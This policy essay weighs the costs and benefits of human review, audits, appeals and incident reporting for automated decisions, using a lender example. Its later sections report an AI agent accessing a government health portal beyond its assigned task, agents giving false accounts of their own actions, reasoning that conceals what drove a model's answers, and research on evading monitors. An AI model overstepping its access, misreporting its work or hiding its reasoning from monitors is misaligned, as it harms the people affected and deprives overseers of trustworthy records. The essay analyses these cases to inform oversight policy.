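If reviewers catch half the errors, checking everything costs more than having no oversight. Reviewers must catch about 63% of errors (2 ÷ 3.15) for checking everything to be worthwhile. Checking only the risky half is worthwhile once they catch a third of the errors there, because each check costs a third of the expected harm. Checking the safe half isn't worthwhile even with perfect reviewers.

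These figures leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers catch 70% of the software's mistakes, checking every decision saves €205,000 a year. But 69 new errors would cancel that saving, and reviewers would make that many by wrongly changing fewer than one in 1,000 of the software's correct decisions.

Quick reviews need to catch far fewer errors to pay for themselves. At 25 cents each, 30-second approvals of all 100,000 decisions would cost €25,000, and catching nine errors would cover that. The lender might sensibly pay for these reviews, but they would protect borrowers very little, because more than 1,000 errors could remain.

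### Huq on a right to a human decision

Someone might want a human to make a decision even if the human is no more accurate than a machine. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for such a right, mainly against governments, and found none of them sufficient.

Huq starts with accuracy. American constitutional law entitles people to a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not to a correct decision. Huq thinks machines usually make fewer errors than people on predictions that both can make. Errors by either may fall more heavily on one racial group.

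The chance to be heard is a more plausible reason to require a human decision-maker. People may value taking part in a decision even when they can't change the outcome, but Huq doubts that this requires a human judge. A welfare claimant might find it more humiliating to have a hurried official go through her failings than to deal with software. She might also hope that a person would show mercy, but nobody has a right to that.

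A human decision-maker may also have facts that the software lacks. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person looked into it. Taylor's case resembles that of the borrower with the namesake, and it seems to call for human review after an adverse outcome.

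Huq replies that we should consider everyone who would use such a right. People with bad cases will appeal too, and reviewers will sometimes believe them. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. More human discretion can also make a system less fair. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, sentencing differences between judges almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew. Huq would rather improve the software's data than correct its mistakes one at a time. Individual corrections can delay that improvement.

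The lender's figures support part of this argument. In the earlier example, reviewing 3,000 contested refusals saves borrowers €70,000 more than it costs. If reviewers also approved loans that the software had rightly refused, at a cost of €3,000 each, 24 such mistakes would wipe out the gain. That is fewer than one in 100 of the 2,600 people who were rightly refused. A reviewer who relies on how sincere people sound could easily make that many mistakes, but one who compares two dates of birth would make very few. Successful appeals can also show the lender which data to fix, so correcting individual cases doesn't have to delay fixing the wider problem.

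Huq next considers whether a government owes people reasons and individual treatment. Officials often give no reasons, while an algorithm's designers build their reasons into it in advance. Officials also generalise about groups, and software can consider individual facts. Huq does see a narrower problem with using statistics to hold someone responsible for a past act. If the state punishes people because others like them usually offend, they gain nothing by obeying the law, so the punishment doesn't deter. On that reasoning, group statistics are a better basis for predicting whether a borrower will repay than for accusing a driver of fraud.

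The last argument for requiring a human concerns society as a whole: the requirement could discourage the overuse of a dangerous power, such as drone strikes, or limit the power of large organisations. But an individual right works only if scattered people choose to use it, and Huq expects audits and other institutional checks to serve these aims better.

Huq would still not let machines make decisions that involve moral judgment, lack enough data or have no clear outcome to predict. For other decisions, he tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's common standards of performance. A system like MiDAS, which was usually wrong when it alleged fraud, would fail any serious version of this test. But the right offers little to a borrower whom good software misjudges,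 because Huq does not think an error alone shows that anyone has wronged her.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, are more concerned with that borrower. Every statistical rule suits some people badly, through no fault of their own. They argue that before a decision-maker harms someone by applying such a rule, it must take care to rule out that the rule suits her badly. The greater the possible harm, the more care it must take.

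How much care is enough depends on three factors. The first is individualisation, or how much of a person's situation the rule takes into account. More detail usually helps, but when a medical model compares a patient with similar past patients, each added detail leaves fewer of them to compare her with. The second is uncertainty. More information can reduce some of it, but no file can show whether a borrower will lose her job next year. The third is harm, which determines how much uncertainty is acceptable.

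Two applicants might both have a predicted 20% chance of default, but with one prediction based on ten years of records and the other on six months. Under this right, the lender would have to do more before refusing the second applicant. If it didn't, she could complain without proving that the refusal was a mistake. Such proof is often impossible. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a defendant who is denied bail and so can never prove that he would have come to court.

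They base the right on dignity, meaning respect for what is particular about each person. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1976, when it rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record.

This right doesn't always require a human. A lender could use software that recognises applicants with little credit history and asks them for more documents. People are more useful when the important fact falls outside the fixed set of inputs that most models accept. The right is harder to apply to credit than to bail. Cen and Raghavan want an uncertain decision-maker to choose the less harmful option, but lending to someone who can't repay may harm her more than refusing the loan.

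### Whether people find human decisions fairer

Job applicants care a great deal about having a person decide. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who decided, how often the system wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and which safeguards it offered. The table shows how each feature affected how often applicants chose a system.

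| Feature | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

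Applicants didn't value human review more in systems that made more mistakes, which suggests they wanted it for more than correcting mistakes. They may value being heard for its own sake, but Wang and colleagues can't rule out other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that review would work in a bad system, or taken the offer of review as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate.

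Applicants liked a system in which the AI screens first almost as much as one in which a person could see every application, even though no person reads the applications the AI rejects. A legislature that relied on such preferences could satisfy people with a system in which a human is involved but never looks at their case.

The choices were also hypothetical, and applicants gave up nothing to get the safeguards. Lending may differ from hiring. In Yurrita Semperena's first experiment, which used a loan scenario, human oversight may have had no clear effect because the human only supervised the software. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

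### Before every decision or after a refusal

Accuracy can justify a human check before a decision, but only where reviewers catch enough errors to cover the cost of checking. For the lender, that is the risky half of applications. A hearing after a refusal can't replace these checks entirely, because people who receive loans they can't afford are unlikely to contest the decision.

A hearing after the decision can usually give a borrower the chance to speak, and it may even suit her better because she then knows which reasons she has to answer. But the reviewer must be able to change the result. Wang and colleagues cite research from 1990 in which people judged a process fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to affect the decision. A company could therefore seem fairer by offering a hearing that can't change the decision.

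The hearing has to come before the decision takes effect if a later one could not undo the harm. A driver who can't work while his account is blocked loses income that a successful appeal may not restore, and a patient may not be able to wait for treatment. Even then, only decisions against the person need a hearing. The right to be an exception also applies before any harm occurs, but it requires the most care for serious and uncertain decisions and hardly any for approving a safe loan.

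People may also want somebody to answer for the decision. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects human oversight with aspects of fairness that include accountability and empathy. But a loan officer who can't change the model is a poor choice to answer for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires a link to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A named manager with the power to withdraw the software would meet that requirement without reading any loan applications.

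Huq argues that software shouldn't make decisions that need moral judgment. For ordinary loans, the only reason to involve a person in every decision, including approvals, is the belief that no machine should judge a human being. If reviewers catch half the errors, acting on that belief would cost €9.25 more per applicant than checking only the risky half, or €8.50 more if they catch every error.

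## How more capable AI changes the choice

A human check costs about the same however accurate the software is, so it becomes worse value as the software improves. If a newer model cuts both of the lender's error rates tenfold, to 0.2% in the risky half and 0.01% in the safe half, it makes 105 errors a year instead of 1,050, costing applicants €315,000 in total. Checking all 100,000 decisions still costs €2 million. Checking only the risky half costs €1 million and prevents at most €300,000 of harm. A €20 check stops paying for itself once fewer than 0.67% of risky decisions are wrong, which takes only a threefold improvement.

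A lender that faced liability would skip these checks, even if every victim claimed compensation, because a check costs €20 and an unchecked risky decision now does €6 of harm on average. On cost grounds, the lender would be right. A rule that required an employee to check every decision would make the lender pay for the checks anyway.

The right to contest a refusal also loses some of its value. In the earlier example, 3,000 refused applicants asked for a review, 400 of them with good cases, and the reviews saved borrowers more than they cost. If wrong refusals fall tenfold, only 40 people with good cases ask for a review, but the 2,600 whom the software correctly refused still do. At €10 for each 20-minute review, the total cost is €26,400, and borrowers save €10,000. The reviews would break even at about €3.80 each, which pays for seven or eight minutes of an employee's time. A legislature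 might still want the right for reasons of dignity, but the savings from corrected errors would no longer justify 20-minute reviews.

### The failures that remain

Better software may not prevent the system-wide failure, in which a faulty update makes all 50,000 risky decisions wrong. If the yearly chance of that failure stays at 1%, it soon accounts for most of the expected harm.

| | Original software | Improved software |
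|---|---|---|
| Routine errors per year | 1,050 | 105 |
| Expected harm from routine errors | €3.15 million | €0.315 million |
| Expected harm from system-wide failure | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Share of expected harm from system-wide failure | 32% | 83% |

The lender has only €5 million to lose, so it counts at most €50,000 of that €1.5 million. Liability therefore works worst for the remaining harm.

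The 1% figure could rise or fall. A more capable model might detect that thousands of applicants suddenly seem to have no income. But staff who hardly ever see a mistake may stop looking for one, and the lender may have dismissed the people who would have noticed. If the chance of failure also fell tenfold, the failure's share of expected harm would go back to 32%.

Even then, requiring the lender to check 100 random decisions a week would be worthwhile. The checks would cost €104,000 a year and, with a 0.1% chance of failure, would prevent about €147,000 of expected harm. So as routine errors become rare, oversight should shift from checking each decision toward checking whether the system as a whole still works.

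Small faults are harder to catch this way. If an update made one decision in 100 wrong, the weekly sample would contain about one error, up from one every nine or ten weeks. Staff would have to count errors for several weeks to notice the change.

### When many lenders use one model

A fault can spread much further if many lenders buy the same model. If 20 lenders of this size installed the faulty update, it would cause €3 billion of harm, but their combined assets would be only €100 million.

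Sharing a model also makes ordinary errors worse for the people they affect. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 1% of reliable applicants. If their errors are independent, a reliable borrower who applies to all three has a one-in-a-million chance of being refused by all of them. If they use the same model and the same data, the chance is one in 100. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second she can't get around a mistake by trying another lender.

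Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even if the algorithm is the most accurate tool available. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own less accurate staff. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose repeats the first one's misjudgements instead of judging independently. The two firms can then make worse hires overall, even though using the algorithm is the best choice for each. Oversight triggered by harm can't easily deal with this, because neither firm was careless.

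Uniformity benefits applicants in some ways. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a larger market and found that a shared algorithm gives more applicants their first choice. It also reduces the advantage of people who can afford to apply to many places, since extra applications no longer give them more chances of a lucky assessment.

Buying from different developers may not restore independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. If this pattern holds for credit decisions, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will affect the same people.

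A developer can reduce the damage more cheaply than 20 lenders can. It could release each update to one lender for a week before sending it to the other 19. If that lender's weekly checks revealed the income fault, the harm would be about €2.9 million, compared with about €58 million if all 20 had installed the update at once and found the fault after a week. A borrower's complaint could not trigger this precaution, because the developer has to limit the release before most of the errors occur.

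### Cheaper complaints and cheaper checks

More capable AI could also raise q, the chance that a harmful decision leads to a successful claim or appeal. A refused borrower can give an AI assistant the lender's letter and her own bank statements, ask whether they match, and have it draft the appeal. This would help at several steps of the detection chain, but only if the letter has enough detail to compare with her records. People with weak cases could also appeal with little effort, so the lender might receive many more appeals, with a smaller share that have merit.

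The lender can also use AI to check its decisions. If a second model reviewed every file for 20 cents, the reviews would cost €20,000 a year, and catching seven of the 105 errors would pay for them. But the second model will miss any mistakes it shares with the first, and the two may share mistakes even if different developers built them. Like a human reviewer, the second model would probably catch more errors if it had evidence that the first did not use.

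### What an agent did, and who found out

A loan refusal reaches a particular person on a particular day, but an AI agent may take thousands of steps to complete a task and can harm someone who doesn't know the agent exists.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

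OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the Australian government another four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours after it was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information.

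The portal's owner had not complained in those 12 weeks because it did not know about the breach. A claim for damages would probably have achieved little anyway, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), he still considered the incident "completely unacceptable" and said a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious. His government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models. It could act on either failure even if the incident did little damage.

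Reporting duties depend on the developer noticing what its agents do. Agents sometimes give false accounts of their own actions, so the developer needs records that the agents did not write.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting against their developer's intentions. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods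 would detect a higher risk.

Limited capability is weak reassurance about future models, because that safeguard disappears as models become more capable. Anthropic listed as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

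### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text were reliable, it would be excellent evidence for a process trigger to use. An inspector could see why the software refused someone a loan, or whether an agent knew it was breaking into a website.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it in 39%. If credit software behaved like this, its reasoning might cite a borrower's short employment history when her postcode had decided the case. A refusal letter based on that reasoning would look complete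 but give her the wrong explanation.

A model's written reasoning is more useful to an inspector when the model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their aims on such tasks. A long computer break-in may require written planning, while a model can score a loan application without any. On this evidence, an inspector should trust the written reasoning more when investigating an agent's break-in than a loan refusal.

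That advantage may be shrinking. Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

A lender can test a loan decision by running the application again without the recorded default and seeing whether the answer changes. This is a better test than reading the model's reasoning, and it works even if the model wrote nothing, although changing one fact at a time can miss factors that matter only in combination. Repeating an agent's work is harder, because the websites it used may have changed and it may take different steps. An investigator would need records of each command the agent ran and each file it opened.

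### When nearly every decision involves AI

A rule triggered by the use of AI can direct attention to risky decisions only if AI decisions are riskier than other decisions. Suppose the lender's staff still decide 10,000 applications and get 1.5% of them wrong. The improved software decides the other 90,000 and gets 0.105% wrong. If the two groups of applicants are alike, the staff make 150 errors and the software makes about 95. A right that applies only to solely automated decisions would cover the software's errors but not the staff's.

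A looser test, such as whether AI materially influenced the decision, would cover both groups if the staff also used AI scores, but a reviewer still wouldn't know where the errors are. Knowing which applicants had unusual credit histories would help far more, because their half of the applications contains 100 of the improved software's 105 errors.

Disclosure rules have the same weakness. According to Min's *The ADM moment*, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose from 10 December 2026 how computer programs make or substantially contribute to significant decisions about people. Once every bank's privacy policy describes such programs, a borrower can't use the disclosures to find a bank that works differently.

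Min argues that rights over automated decisions will last because they rest on self-determination. If oversight exists to correct a machine's mistakes, the case for it weakens as machines become more accurate than people, but a person's claim to control how others decide about her doesn't depend on error rates. This is a good reason to keep a right to object or to be heard, but a weaker reason to make the lender review every decision, because many borrowers may prefer the software once it makes far fewer mistakes than the staff.

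Min also thinks privacy law suits agents better than AI-specific laws do, because it applies whenever someone processes personal data, while AI laws mainly control which systems enter the market. But a rule about personal data would not have covered the Medicare breach if the agent accessed no personal information, as OpenAI's review suggests.

Many of an agent's actions are not decisions about a person. Suppose the lender uses an agent to maintain its database, and the agent changes how incomes are stored. The agent has not assessed any loan application, but its change could cause the €150 million failure when the credit model next reads the data. A process trigger would have to cover the agent's power to alter the database, because a trigger limited to "decisions" would apply only once the refusals began.

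### Rules for frontier developers

Developers of the most capable models also face the question of what should trigger oversight before anyone has used a model to cause harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed legislation that would apply during development and bind his own company. The rules would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside each company. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

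The waiting period is purely a process trigger, because it would apply even if the new model had never misbehaved. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human control. If a legislature waited for such a process to cause harm, people might no longer be able to correct it.

The law would have to define which models are capable enough to be covered. Legislators have often used the amount of training computation, which is easy to state as a number. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better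 algorithms.

A fixed computation threshold covers fewer models as training methods improve. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, one that would have needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs only 5 × 10²⁵ and falls below the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that such improvements also undermine proposed international agreements, which would monitor only large computing clusters. Computation is still useful for regulators to track, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But it may be a better measure of who can do a lot of research than of how dangerous one model is.

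OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in response. Pretraining loss is a closer measure of capability than computation is, but it doesn't capture the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much more capable without its pretraining loss changing.

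Developers could also game a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a loss limit would be useful alongside other measures, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

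A regulator could instead test for a dangerous ability, but experts may disagree about the results. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that can automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. If crossing it triggered a legal duty, Anthropic and METR might disagree about whether the duty had begun.

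Outsiders would also struggle to settle that disagreement. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

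Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model that scores well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it, so an auditor can verify that a developer ran its tests and still not know whether the model is safe. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can use it to develop better standards.

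Amodei's earlier essay on slowing development also drew criticism because of who wrote it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Legislation addresses part of this objection, but if the legal trigger depends on measurements that only developers can make, they will still have a large influence over when the law applies.

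### The case for stronger remedies after harm

These measurement problems also support the opposite conclusion. If nobody can tell in advance which model is dangerous, perhaps the law should put more effort into dealing with harm after it occurs. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that research on responsible AI has concentrated too much on prevention. Some harms appear only when people use a system, and neither risk assessments nor audits can reliably predict them. Tran considers strict liability, shared compensation funds and other arrangements that countries already use for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries.

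A fund would help most where a company can't pay. If 100 lenders each had a 1% yearly chance of the €150 million failure, one would fail in an average year, and a yearly contribution of €1.5 million from each lender would cover the victims' losses. Borrowers would not have to depend on their own lender's €5 million. But if a single model served all 100 lenders, they might fail together, and the fund would need €15 billion at once. Equal contributions, like flat insurance premiums, would also give a lender no reason to run its weekly checks.

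Remedies after harm are harder to obtain across borders. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient might know how to sue the local company but not whether the American developer is also responsible. Tran accepts that rivalry between governments makes a binding international scheme unlikely soon, and describes the options without proposing one.

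Unpredictability is a good reason to improve compensation, because some harm will get past any test, but it is a weaker reason to delay prevention. Weekly samples, staged updates and independent logs can limit a failure that nobody foresaw, since they don't require anyone to predict its cause. Compensation also can't begin until somebody discovers the harm, and in the Medicare case, for 12 weeks, only the company responsible could have discovered it.

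## Combining the two triggers

Legislators can use complaints and accidents to find where a decision process is failing. They can also use information about risk to choose which decisions to examine before anyone complains. Four designs each combine the triggers in one of these ways.

| Design | Input | Action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties tiered by stakes | An assessment of the system before use | Stricter duties, such as a human decision, at higher levels | Somebody has to judge the risk in advance |
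| Random audits | A sample of decisions nobody appealed | An estimate of the error rate, then repairs | Small samples miss rare errors and gaps between groups |
| Incident reports | Harm or a near miss | A review of the whole system | The company has to notice and report it |
| Appeal patterns | A cluster of successful appeals | An investigation of the shared cause | Many victims never appeal |

To compare these designs, assume that all 1,050 of the lender's yearly errors are wrongful refusals and that it correctly refuses another 30,000 people. A full review costs €20 and is always correct. Wrongly refused applicants appeal 20% of the time, and correctly refused applicants appeal 5% of the time.

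### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government sorts its automated systems into four levels before it uses them. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* bases the levels on how serious a decision's effects are and how easily they can be reversed. Effects are often brief and reversible at Level I and often irreversible at Level IV. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level IV system also needs review by at least two experts and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

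The decision process triggers these duties, but the directive also has a harm trigger. At the higher levels, a department that denies someone a benefit or service must explain why in plain language. It must also tell people about any existing way to challenge the decision, although the directive creates no new right of appeal.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers software that supports a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the directive may also cover an AI agent that delegates tasks or carries out transactions. Amendments in June 2025 were meant to improve testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

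Departments work out the level themselves with a questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026). The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions. A system with more than half of the risk points is at Level III or above. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, it can take 15% off its risk score. A system with 95 risk points (56%) would then drop to about 81 (48%), moving it from Level III to Level II, where no person has to take part in the decision.

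The scoring also favours simple systems. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact. A system with full marks for impact and type of decision, but no other points, would score 60, or 36%, and reach only Level II. A real system would score some points elsewhere, but Robodebt showed that software can be harmful without being complicated.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so knowing less about a system can lower its level. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

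Outsiders can check these scores only if departments publish them. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be public "and some are". Departments had published only 18 at the time of an older article in The Conversation, *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

The government has since released a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries described the technology but left out much of the human judgement, training and uncertainty involved in using it. The paper concluded that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability". It studied what departments wrote in the register, so its findings don't show how officials use the systems.

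Canada's levels apply to a whole system, so if the lender had to follow the directive, all 100,000 decisions would be at the same level, however risky each one was. A person would have to decide every application at Level III and none at Level II. To check only the risky half, the lender would need a second set of tiers within its own system.

### Audits of decisions nobody appealed

Auditors can look for wrongful harm without waiting for a victim to come forward, as HHS OIG did when it sampled Medicare Advantage denials. Checking 1,000 random decisions would cost the lender €20,000 and should find about 10 errors. If auditors found 10, the true error rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%, which would be enough to disprove a developer's claim of 0.1%.

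Ten errors are too few to compare groups. Suppose a fifth of applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the software makes twice as many errors per decision for them as for everyone else. The sample should then contain about three errors affecting minority applicants and seven affecting the majority. If the error rate were the same for both groups, the auditor would expect about two and eight, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

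The auditor could find more errors for the same money by sampling only refusals that nobody appealed. Of these 29,340 refusals, 840 would be wrong, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about 29 errors. The auditor could also use that result and the 210 successful appeals to estimate that only about a fifth of the people wrongly refused had appealed.

Very rare errors would still go undetected. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that even a representative sample may miss rare harmful outcomes. If a fault affected one decision in 10,000, it would harm 10 people a year, but a sample of 1,000 decisions would have only about a 10% chance of including even one of those cases.

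### Incident and near-miss reports

When a company reports an accident, a regulator or developer can investigate the whole system instead of compensating one person. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, and then investigate and correct the problem. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about its draft guidance, lists detecting risks early and acting quickly among the aims.

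Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The law firm Freshfields notes that under the draft guidance, the AI can cause the harm indirectly, through a human decision. So a lender could not avoid this trigger by having an employee sign each loan refusal.

However, a rights violation counts only if it occurs on a large scale, according to *Serious incident reporting*, a page by the compliance company Standard Intelligence. An example is credit software that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods. An error affecting one borrower, such as confusing her with someone who has the same name, would not qualify.

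It is also doubtful whether anyone has to report such incidents yet. The high-risk requirements for uses such as credit scoring don't apply until December 2027, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is among the provisions that the EU did not postpone, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law-firm briefing. But like the right to an explanation in Article 86, it depends on the postponed rules that classify a system as high-risk.

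Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. This duty has applied since August 2025, as the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve actual harm. One is closer to a near miss and covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt and the reported facts don't show that kind of deception.

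Reporting speed matters most when many companies share a model, because even a deadline that seems short by legal standards can give a fault time to do a lot of harm. If 20 lenders install the faulty update that misreads incomes and one of them discovers the fault after a week, the harm is already about €58 million. If the other 19 keep using the update for another 15 days before the report arrives, they add about €117 million.

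A near-miss rule could catch the fault even earlier, if the first lender's staff noticed it before any letters went out. But companies will report fewer near misses if each report could lead to a fine. American aviation regulators therefore give pilots limited protection from penalties when they promptly report certain safety problems. A similar rule could protect lenders that report quickly and still penalise those that hide a fault.

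### Appeal patterns

Appeals can also reveal a shared fault if someone groups them by cause. The lender's customers win 210 appeals a year, or about 18 a month. Suppose identity mix-ups normally account for one of these, and a new fault then causes 50 extra mix-ups in a month. If 20% of the affected customers appeal, the monthly count of mix-up appeals rises from one to about 11. Random audits of 1,000 decisions a year would cover only about 83 that month and would more likely than not miss all 50 mix-ups.

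The comparison reverses if borrowers can't see the mistake. If each of the 50 victims had only a 1% chance of appealing, there would probably be no appeals, and only continued sampling could find the fault.

In Robodebt and MiDAS, people won their cases but the agencies didn't fix the cause of the errors. A law could address this by requiring an investigation after, say, five appeals with the same cause succeed in a month. However, this would give the lender a reason to reject good appeals or record different causes for them. An outside reviewer would have to recheck some of the rejected appeals.

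The remedy also has to reach the developer. Kretschmer and colleagues note that the company dealing with the public may be technically unable to correct a model, and that nobody can retrain a model for every complaint. A lender could correct a borrower's file on its own, but it would need the developer's help to stop the software from confusing other people.

### What the designs would cost the lender

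Appeals cost little to review but leave most of the harm uncorrected. The lender reviews 1,710 appeals for €34,200, and borrowers recover €630,000. The 840 people who were wrongly refused and didn't appeal still lose €2.52 million in total.

| Design | Cost of checks | Harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | €0 | €3.15 million | €3.15 million |
| Audit of 1,000 random decisions | €20,000 | €3.12 million | €3.14 million |
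| Appeals only | €34,200 | €2.52 million | €2.55 million |
| Checks on the risky half | €1.0 million | €0.15 million | €1.15 million |
| Checks on every refusal before it is sent | €621,000 | €0 | €0.62 million |

The audit looks poor because the table includes only the 10 or so errors it corrects directly. If the audit also led the lender to make repairs that prevented a tenth of all errors, it would save about another €300,000. The table omits incident reports and investigations of appeal patterns because their value also depends on the repairs that follow.

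Checking only the risky half of decisions requires reliable information in advance about which ones are risky. If the tiers were no better than chance, checking half of the decisions would cost €2.58 million in total, slightly more than relying on appeals.

The cheapest design in the table is to check every refusal before sending it. The software's answer determines which cases are checked, so there is no need to predict risk. The EU's platform work directive similarly requires a human to decide on account suspensions. But checking refusals is cheapest here only because all the errors are assumed to be refusals. It would miss loans that borrowers can't repay, and if more than about 180 of the 1,050 errors were such loans, checking the risky half would be cheaper.

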